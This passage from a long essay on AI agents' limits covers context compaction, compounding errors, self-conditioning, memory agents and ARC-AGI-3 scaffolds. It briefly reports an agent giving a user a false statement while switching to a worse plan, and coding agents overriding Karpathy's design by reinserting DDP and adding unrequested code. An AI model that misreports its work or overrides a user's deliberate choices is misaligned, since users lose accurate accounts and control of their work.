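These results seem compatible with the lost decision. A software benchmark gives the agent a written description of the bug, and the agent's progress is in the code files, which compaction doesn't touch. An agent that forgets its plan can reread both and make a new one, and if the tests pass, it doesn't matter that the plan changed. But the user in the Pi session had reason to object, because the new plan was worse and came with a false statement. Stronger models probably also write better summaries and notice gaps more often. On this reading, compaction does little harm when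 the state of the work is in files and much more when part of it is only in the conversation. In office work, a lot of it is only in the conversation, including objections somebody raised in passing and options the team has already ruled out.

### Losing track with the information in view

An agent can also fail while everything it needs is still in the context window. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes web agents that completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but less than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history of interaction. The agents mostly lost track of the original objective or got stuck in loops. Coding agents in long conversations re-read files, repeated tool calls that had already failed, and wrote redundant summaries that filled the window further. The studies behind these findings date from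 late 2025, so the numbers may well be too pessimistic for current models.

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem "behavioral state decay". In one of its examples, a customer of a simulated airline claimed Gold status. The agent looked up the account and found an ordinary member, but later issued compensation based on the customer's claim. The correct status was in the record but no longer influenced what the agent did.

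The design of the transformer offers a partial explanation. To produce each token, the network takes weighted averages over the earlier tokens, and the weights in each average add up to one. A single line about membership status shares that weight with tens of thousands of other tokens, and a recent, emphatic request may receive more of it. Human employees also forget things they read earlier, but they forget what the task is less often than the agents these studies describe.

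### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that the steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the job. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

$$P = p^n$$

At 99% per step, the agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9% it does so 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to get the number of steps at which the success rate drops to some level $s$:

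$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half on the whole task, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two agents, even though one can do tasks ten times as long. The paper's title refers to how improvements that look like diminishing returns on short tests can be large improvements on long tasks.

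Now let the agent catch and repair a share $r$ of its errors before they do any harm. A step goes permanently wrong only if the agent makes an error and fails to repair it, so

$$P = \left[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

With $p$ at 99% and $r$ at 90%, one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% without error correction to about 90%. Checking its work helps the agent as much as making a tenth as many errors at each step would. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, and over 1,000 steps it is back to 37%.

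The curve changes shape if no error is permanent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests modelling an agent as being either on track or off track, with some chance of moving between the two at every step. If it slips with probability $e$ and gets back with probability $r$, its chance of being on track settles at

$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

An agent that goes off course on 1% of steps, and has only a 10% chance of recovering on each step after that, has a 91% chance of being on course after 100 steps and the same chance after 100,000. The length of job it can handle therefore depends much more on how often it makes errors it can't undo than on its overall error rate.

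### LeCun's argument that the errors must win

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, laid out a well-known argument against language models in March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Each token a model produces has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If those chances are independent, he said, the probability of staying inside the set falls exponentially with length. For an answer of $n$ tokens, each with probability $p$ of staying inside, it is $p^n$. He called independence "a very strong assumption", but this did little to reduce his confidence. In September 2025 he told a seminar at New York University that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", as PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports. Autoregressive models produce one token at a time, each based on the ones before.

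Miranda accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions: the chance of an error is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. The argument depends most on the last assumption, which is also the least realistic for an agent. A coding agent that writes a faulty line runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the line. Models without tools can also correct themselves by writing "wait, that's wrong" and starting a calculation again.

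The assumption of a constant error rate fails too. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), errors concentrate on a small number of key tokens, while grammar and context all but fix the rest. With $k$ key tokens out of $n$, the chance of a correct text becomes

$$P \approx (1-e_{key})^{k}\,(1-e_{non})^{n-k}$$

If a model had a 1% chance of error on every token, a text of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. That can't be right, because models routinely write coherent text of that length. If only 50 of the tokens are key choices and the rest are practically safe, the text would be correct about 61% of the time. But a text twice as long may contain twice as many key choices, in which case the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially with length. It still makes sense to count decisions instead of tokens, and there are far fewer of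 them.

Fridman put a version of the objection to LeCun, asking whether there wasn't a kind of gravitational pull towards the truth. LeCun answered that training covers only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts and that a model will produce nonsense on the rest. That may or may not be true, but it concerns unfamiliar questions rather than long answers, since a model could fail on an unfamiliar question at the first token. As an argument about length, LeCun's reasoning shows only that any agent, including a person, will eventually fail if it keeps making errors that nothing can repair.

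### Errors that resist repair

Dropping the assumption that errors are independent doesn't necessarily help the models, because one error can also make others more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the best open-weight model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written-out reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

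The researchers then replaced the earlier answers in a model's history with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but they still did worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It follows fairly naturally from pre-training, since a network that has learned to continue texts plausibly will tend to continue a list of wrong sums with another wrong sum. This may also partly explain why agents get stuck repeating a failed command, since three attempts in the context window make a fourth a likely continuation.

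*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple approximation for errors of this kind. If $\bar{q}$ is the chance of failure at a step when everything before it was correct, and $c$ is the strength of the effect of earlier errors, then the chance of failure at step $t$ is roughly

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With a base rate of 0.1% and $c$ at 0.02, numbers chosen here only for illustration, the chance of failure is seven times as high at step 100 as at step 1. The paper doesn't fit either value to data. Self-conditioning leaves the chance of a perfect run at $p^n$, because until the first error the agent has no errors of its own to imitate. After that, self-conditioning makes it harder for the agent to recover, because the errors in its record make further errors more likely.

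Developers had already found a remedy, at least for this task. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at the task rather than merely continue the text. The scaffold also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by letting the model approach each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If every error were fatal, GPT-5 could make only about one error per 10,000 additions, and even fewer per token, since each addition takes several tokens. These models date from 2025, so self-conditioning is better seen as a flaw that a change in training largely removed than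 as a permanent property of language models.

A model that can be misled by its own history might do better with a fresh context for every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this in *LEAD* with a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces swap places in $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. The model received the winning strategy and the current position, made one move and passed the new position to a fresh copy. This generally worked better than doing everything in one context. But each copy had no record of earlier moves from which to notice a mistake, so errors could not be corrected, a problem Pushkin and Abbé call the no-recovery bottleneck.

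The problem was serious because the errors were unevenly distributed. The model was almost always right on most moves, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time, and in the same way, so taking many votes on each move did not help. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 100% of runs with 14 pieces a side, 0% with 15 and 96% with 16. A constant error rate would not produce that pattern. Presumably the puzzle with 15 pieces a side leads through a position that this model reliably misjudges. Different models failed on different positions, which suggests that a second opinion from another model is more useful than one from the same model.

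The remedy in *LEAD* is to have the model look ahead when its votes are split. It writes out the next eight moves instead of one, from both the current position and the previous one, and a bad move can often be detected because it leads to a contradiction. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle in every run, and the success rate of o4-mini, an older model, rose from 0% to 76% on the 13-piece puzzle. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) similarly found that agents that chose one step at a time in planning problems rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that looked ahead recovered wherever the first mistake occurred. The models in the puzzle experiments weren't allowed to use tools, and a model with a code editor could write a short program to solve the puzzle. The experiments are useful for understanding errors that a model makes consistently, which asking it again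 won't correct.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) finds that options for recovery shrink as a run goes on, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent at the consulting firm enters the wrong currency in a spreadsheet, it can fix the error on the first day by correcting one cell. By the end of the week, the figure may also be in a draft, a forecast and an email to the client, and the agent can't change an email that has been sent.

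### Memory agents

One way to keep old information influential is to have a second model monitor the first. Wu and colleagues built a memory agent that does this. At every step, it reads the last eight messages, updates a store of facts, requirements and failed attempts, and decides whether to send the working agent a brief reminder. In the airline example, it reminded the working agent to rely on the verified record, and the working agent no longer accepted the customer's claim. In a programming task, it recorded file edits that had repeatedly failed and later suggested a workaround.

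With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and no change to the working agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It also improved from 55.0% to 61.8% on $\tau^2$-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Opus 4.6 gained less when it was the working agent, rising from 43.5% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 66.2% to 68.7% on $\tau^2$-Bench. Its Terminal-Bench gain amounts to two tasks out of 85, which could easily be chance.

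It is less clear that memory was responsible. Opus is a stronger model than Sonnet, so some of the improvement may come from having a better model supervise the agent. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing the memory store and letting Opus give advice from the recent messages alone. Counting every customer-service task equally, that version scored 60.8%, against 61.2% for the full system in the same comparison. A memory agent that had to issue a reminder at every step scored 61.5%. The full system leads if the three businesses count equally, mainly because of its airline results. The safe conclusion is that this sort of supervision helps, by about six points here, and that its exact form matters less than the paper suggests. The supervising model must also be competent, since before the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, for the role, it made the agent it supervised perform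 slightly worse.

### Ten days on one experiment

The most ambitious of these scaffolds is Salesforce's, described in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that a long task will outlast any context window, any running program and any person's attention, so everything the agent needs must also be stored outside its context. The design has seven levels, from a single tool call that takes seconds to a goal that takes a week or more. Each level keeps a short file that summarises the level below.

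A timer starts a session called the driver. It reads the files, applies rules it set earlier, decides what to do, hands the work to other sessions, writes down the new state and stops. The driver may read at most forty lines of any log and delegates anything longer. Before an experiment starts, its file contains the hypothesis, the criteria for success and the conditions for giving up. Cheap models do the work first, and a stronger one takes over only after two failed reviews.

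An agent built this way spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. The result was that training collapses if a model learns from attempts by too old a version of itself, and that a certain correction prevents this. The agent confirmed both parts at two model sizes. It ran about 40 experiments over 211 of these work cycles and restarted with an empty context 47 times. A person checked in once a day and handled the 25 questions the agent escalated.

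During the campaign, three sessions left the larger model training at 958 seconds per step without finding out why it was so slow. The driver then listed six possible causes in order of likelihood and sent new directions every thirty minutes, and within one session the time fell to 180 seconds. At important points, a reviewer with no memory of the conversation read the plan and the evidence. It found that a new set of test problems could reward a model that hadn't solved them, and the agent rebuilt the set. A reviewer with a fresh context doesn't see the driver's earlier mistakes, which should protect it from self-conditioning. But if it runs on the same model, it may still make the same consistent errors, which voting couldn't correct in the checkers puzzle.

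This counts against the premise that nothing outside a model can replace the memory it lacks, at least within one task. The work stayed coherent for ten days, although the weights never changed and no context lasted. But Nijkamp and colleagues describe it as an existence proof, and it was only one campaign, with no other scaffold for comparison. It was also a favourable case, because the agent knew from the published paper what it was supposed to find, which makes errors much easier to notice.

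Even here, written notes did not always prevent a repeated mistake. Early on, a session that was supposed to watch a running job stopped before the job did, which left expensive machines idle. The driver added a rule against this to the instructions for every later session, but it happened again. The failure stopped only after a change to the scaffold prevented sessions from ending while their jobs were running.

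## Reasoning and perception on unfamiliar problems

Salesforce's agent spent its ten days reproducing a published result in a field where thousands of papers and public programs show how such experiments usually go. Critics often say that language models do well only on familiar problems like this, because they recombine patterns from their training data and fail when a problem does not resemble that data. Researchers call such a problem "out of distribution". *What LLMs lack*, a forum essay, lists new situations among the main weaknesses of models and calls going out of distribution "a killer for all things DL" (deep learning).

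If this criticism is right, it describes a more serious limit than forgetting. A scaffold can store the fact that the firm no longer takes projects in a certain country, but it can't easily give an agent the ability to reason about arrangements it has never seen before, which every workplace has.

### Karpathy's gradient synchronisation

Karpathy's evidence for the charge came from his own coding. In October 2025 he had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT clone. The project took him just over a month, and he told Patel that coding agents were "not net useful" for most of it.

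His main example concerned the way eight GPUs, the chips that do the computing, train one network together. Each GPU works through different examples and arrives at its own gradient $g_i$. Before the weights change, the GPUs have to pool their results so that all of them apply the same average:

$$g = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} g_i$$

Programmers usually exchange gradients between GPUs with Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), a ready-made container in the PyTorch library that starts the exchange while the GPUs are still computing the gradients. Karpathy had replaced DDP with his own code, which runs inside the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. The agents kept trying to put DDP back. They also added error handling he didn't want, called outdated functions and bloated the code as if it were a commercial product. He thought they had too much memory of the typical ways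 of doing things.

The agents' suspicion was reasonable at first. In most public code of this kind, a missing DDP container probably is a mistake, and a newly hired engineer might well ask about it. But she would drop the question once she read the optimizer and found the exchange there. The agents could read the same code, but apparently gave it less weight than the habits they had picked up from thousands of ordinary programs.

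Karpathy did find some uses for agents. They wrote part of a report generator, a routine task, and helped him rewrite the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. He already had a Python version he fully understood, and tests to check the new one against. Patel remarked that models seemed worst at the kind of code that AI research requires, which matters for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. Karpathy agreed, and said this was why his timelines were longer than other people's.

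His proposed remedy is a "cognitive core". Developers would find ways to remove much of what a model has memorised and keep the part that solves problems. The model would look up facts when needed. With less memorised material to fall back on, it might attend more closely to the code it was reading.

Knowledge and reasoning may not separate so cleanly. A model would have to know what DDP does to see that Karpathy's optimizer did the same job. Human reasoning also relies on familiar content. In a well-known puzzle, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. The psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that about three quarters of their students chose correctly when the rule was about the legal drinking age, but almost none did when a rule with the same logic was about letters and numbers.

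### The same project in 2026

The agents improved within weeks. In November 2025 Karpathy was still writing about 80% of his code by hand and leaving 20% to agents, but by December the proportions had reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released that November, which made coding agents reliable enough for daily use. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*, reported that by March Karpathy hadn't written any code in months.

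Some of the October complaints still applied. Karpathy wrote that the agents still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, didn't ask for clarification, and would write 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do. He compared their errors to a hasty junior developer's and advised people to "watch them like a hawk". *Sequoia Ascent 2026*, a summary of one of his talks, suggests that in April he still described the models' intelligence as jagged, meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder.

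In March Karpathy also had an agent work on nanochat's training code, using a procedure he named autoresearch. The agent changes the code, trains a small network for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats (Karpathy, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that it ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The improvements also worked on a network twice as deep, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to Latent Space. The agent adjusted, among other things, the attention mechanism, the weights' starting values and the optimizer settings.

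Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, methods that developers have used for years to tune neural networks automatically. These methods mostly try random variations or imitate evolution. Karpathy replied that they were useless by comparison, because his agent wrote arbitrary code, learned from its earlier experiments and could search the internet.

Autoresearch nearly reverses the nanochat story, but it was an easier test. The published version has 630 lines and runs on a single GPU, so there are no gradients to synchronise. The agent also got a score after every change, so if it had "corrected" something unusual that was there for good reason, the score would not have improved and the agent would have discarded the change. The agents used on nanochat in October 2025 had no score from which to learn that DDP was unwanted. Karpathy's switch to agents for most of his daily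 programming is probably better evidence that they now misread unusual code less often, though it is one programmer's report.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known experiment in support of the charge is *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They chose puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The other puzzles were a river crossing, a block-rearranging task and the checkers puzzle that Pushkin and Abbé later used.

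The researchers compared models that write out their reasoning with models that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers gave them the solution procedure.

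Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Claude Opus as a co-author. He later described the paper as partly a joke, but two of its objections are serious. The river crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a three-person boat have no solution, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. The longest puzzles also need more output than the models could produce. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves, the models wrote it correctly.

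The objection about impossible puzzles is right, but the one about output limits explains only part of the collapse. At around ten tokens per move, 15 discs take about 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. But the models also failed with ten discs, which take 1,023 moves and only about 10,000 tokens. Accumulated errors are a more likely cause. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right has less than a 1% chance of making 1,023 moves without a mistake, so a model could score zero on whole puzzles while getting nearly every move right.

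Later work supports this reading. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had a small model solve the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by giving each call a single move and letting several calls vote. Pushkin and Abbé's results on the checkers puzzle also support it. Both teams told the model which strategy to follow, so they showed that models can carry out a very long procedure, which the Apple team's models had failed to do even with instructions.

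The Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles on the internet, so failing at it is weak evidence about how models handle unfamiliar problems. The Apple paper also includes a more relevant comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. The researchers suggested that the model hadn't memorised river crossings of that size because they are rare online. That may be right, but the river crossing could well be the harder puzzle despite its shorter solution, because it requires a search among many possible moves, whereas a simple rule gives each move in the tower.

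### LeCun on learning the world from text

Yann LeCun's explanation of why models would fail on unfamiliar problems is that they have read about the world without observing it. He gave the argument in numbers in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. A large model trains on about $10^{13}$ tokens, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes per second:

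$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{7} \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

By this count, the child has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes alone. LeCun concluded that most of what people know about the world comes from observation, and that text omits much of it because people rarely write down what everyone has seen. He would rather train systems on video to predict what happens next in abstract terms, without reproducing every pixel.

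Fridman objected that text is far more compressed than video. LeCun agreed but thought video's redundancy was useful, since a system can only learn to predict something that has structure. The byte count is still weak evidence, because one moment of a child's visual experience is nearly identical to the next. Children born blind also learn how objects behave without sight, though they do have touch and hearing.

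There is also evidence that a network can form a model of something it was trained on only as sequences of symbols. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They could still read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered this internal representation, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This refutes the strongest version of LeCun's claim, that such training can produce only surface patterns. It doesn't settle what a model can learn about a less constrained setting, such as a kitchen, because Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules.

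Developers now also train leading models on images and sound, so "text alone" is becoming a less accurate description of them. LeCun's argument is more useful as a prediction. If models lack a basic ability to work out how things behave, they should do badly in an environment whose rules they have to discover by acting.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released a benchmark that tests almost exactly this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games. Ten members of the public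 attempted each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

A score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a person at the human baseline finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small allowance for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%, and the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number. Because of the squaring, a score of 79% does not mean that a model is 79% as good as a person. If it finished every level, it would have needed only about 12% more actions than the baseline.

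The baseline is also fairly demanding, since it comes from people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. The private games used for official results are harder for both people and models.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. A model that finished only the introductory level of every game at human speed would have earned 6.7% on each five-level game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. These scores gave people who believed that large language models lack cognition good reason to feel confirmed that spring.

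By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

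The way GPT-6 Astra played also counts against LeCun's prediction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Astra had built a model of its environment from its own experience and used it to plan, which Sutton had said AI research essentially didn't have. However, the environments are tiny and nothing in them moves until the player acts, so they are much simpler than LeCun's kitchen table, and what Astra learned stayed in its context window.

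### What the adapted setup changed

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model led to an argument about what produced the higher score. Constantin (2026) attributed it to the scaffold, or "harness", in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Whether that is right depends on what the scaffold did.

OpenAI had looked into the standard setup in July, puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat the video game Pokémon FireRed but could hardly play these small games. It found that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, the model's score on the public games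 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The adapted setup that ARC Prize used for Astra makes the same two changes. It contains no hints about the games, no strategy for exploring them and no tools built for the purpose, so the model itself must have worked out the rules of each unfamiliar game. The 37-point gap between the two setups measures how much Astra's score falls when it loses its reasoning after every move. Its results at different levels of effort fit this explanation. On the standard setup, its score rose from 38.6% with medium reasoning to 62.7% with the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98% and 100% at every level from medium up, presumably because it no longer had to work out the game again each turn.

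So Constantin's headline is misleading as a verdict on reasoning, though it is right that a single number doesn't describe the model alone. The adapted setup is also more realistic for someone who wants to use an agent, since OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

The foundation had good reasons to distrust scaffolds. In early tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers at Duke had built while looking at a few of the games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold, so the human ingenuity that went into the scaffold didn't carry over. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, is a less clear case. Its scaffold makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. These instructions could help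 in investigating anything, but people supplied them. The team also ran the scaffold only on the public games, and reran low-scoring games with a second model, keeping the better result.

An open model can also do well if it saves what it learns. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try a few actions at a time and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that outlast the context window. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition, using one GPU and no internet connection. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning team finished with 72.56%. However, competitors build their systems for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of how a general-purpose model handles something new.

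A similar doubt applies to the commercial models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles like those in a benchmark, then train on the solutions, so that little in the real test is new. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Gemini 3, for instance, used the right colour for each number in those puzzles without being told the code. The new benchmark's private games deliberately differ from its public ones, which makes this harder to do. The scores alone can't show how much of the rise from 0.5% to 79% came from practice on similar games.

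### Proofs nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics are a natural test of whether models only repeat what they have seen, because their proofs can't be in the training data. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is about networks of points and lines in which removing any single line never disconnects points that were connected. It says that every such network has a collection of closed loops that together run along each line exactly twice.

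Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis, open since 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first version had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

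These results show that models can produce something new. Karpathy's statement that they are "not very good at code that has never been written before" may have been fair in October 2025, but a general version of that claim would have ruled out the Riemann hypothesis result a year later.

A weaker form of the charge is easier to defend. The foundation's paper argues that models can automate a field if their training has covered its knowledge well and if answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions because it has a vast literature and proof checkers like Lean. On this view, a model can go beyond what people have written in a field it knows thoroughly and still fail in one it doesn't. The paper also says that human reasoning is "not bound by domain knowledge", but the card puzzle suggests that this is an exaggeration.

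In July, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to show that models struggle with unfamiliar problems, because it had solved a famous conjecture but scored only 7.8% on games that members of the public can finish. The same model came much closer to the average tester on the public games once it had access to its earlier reasoning. Later models did well on the private games, where there is no literature to draw on and the only feedback is what happens on the grid and whether a level ends. However, the end of a level is still a clear sign of success, which a lot of office work lacks.

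### A test battery designed for people

Open problems and odd games each test a narrow range of abilities. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole range in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human testing. The list has ten domains, each worth ten points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.

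GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It got seven out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 got zero, and four out of ten for visual processing. It got zero for storing long-term memories because its weights are frozen.

An average score hides a gap of that kind. The paper warns that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired if it scored zero on memory storage, much like a person with amnesia. It also discourages giving credit for workarounds, which it calls "capability contortions", such as using an enormous context window in place of lasting memory. That rule is sensible for comparing minds but less so for predicting what an agent can do at work, where a well-used file may work just as well as lasting memory.

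It's also doubtful that tests for people measure the same abilities in a model. Psychologists arrived at these domains by giving many tests to many people and grouping the tests whose scores were correlated. A short test can stand for a broad ability only because of those correlations, and nobody has shown that they hold for language models. For example, a person who can repeat a long list of digits in a working memory test is usually good at keeping track of other things too. A model can copy thousands of digits from its context window, yet the airline agent described earlier ignored a membership status that was in its window.

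The profile of scores is more informative than the total, and later developments fit it quite well. On-the-spot reasoning had already improved from zero to seven points and, judging from the games, has kept improving quickly. Deployed models still don't store new memories in their weights. Karpathy's list of complaints also covered vision, the other low score above, since he said agents weren't multimodal enough.

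### Seeing what is in a picture

The games in ARC-AGI-3 hardly test vision, because the models receive each grid as text. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, does test it. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

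Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Their own benchmark probably overstates how often the worst failures occur in ordinary use, since they started from known failures. But those failures still matter to an employer. An agent that reads each of 20 charts correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, reads all 20 correctly only 54% of the time.

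More reasoning helped much less on the visual questions than on the written ones. A likely explanation is that a model first converts an image into lists of numbers, one for each small patch, and then reasons from those. If the conversion loses a thin line or the exact position of a label, further reasoning can't recover it, though a scaffold that lets the model zoom in and look again might.

A model with weak visual perception can still use a screen. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from images of the screen alone, and through Codex it beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. In most such games, a player who misreads the screen wastes a turn and can look again, but if an agent misreads a digit on a scanned invoice, the firm may pay the wrong amount before anybody notices.

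## Judgement when feedback is late or unclear

A wrong payment usually shows up in the accounts, but the consulting firm may never learn whether some of its decisions were right. If a partner turns down a proposal, nobody learns how the project would have gone. If she accepts it, the result may not be known for a year, and it will also reflect the economy and the client's own mistakes. Deciding well in such cases is most of what people mean by judgement. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. These decisions are hard to score, which is a reason to expect models to be worse at judgement than at code.

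### How a score changes the weights

The basic method is called the policy gradient. Write $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token $y_t$ after all the tokens before it. The model writes an attempt of $T$ tokens, and a checker gives the whole attempt a score $R$. If $b$ is the average score over many attempts at the same problem and $\eta$ is the step size, training changes the weights by

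$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

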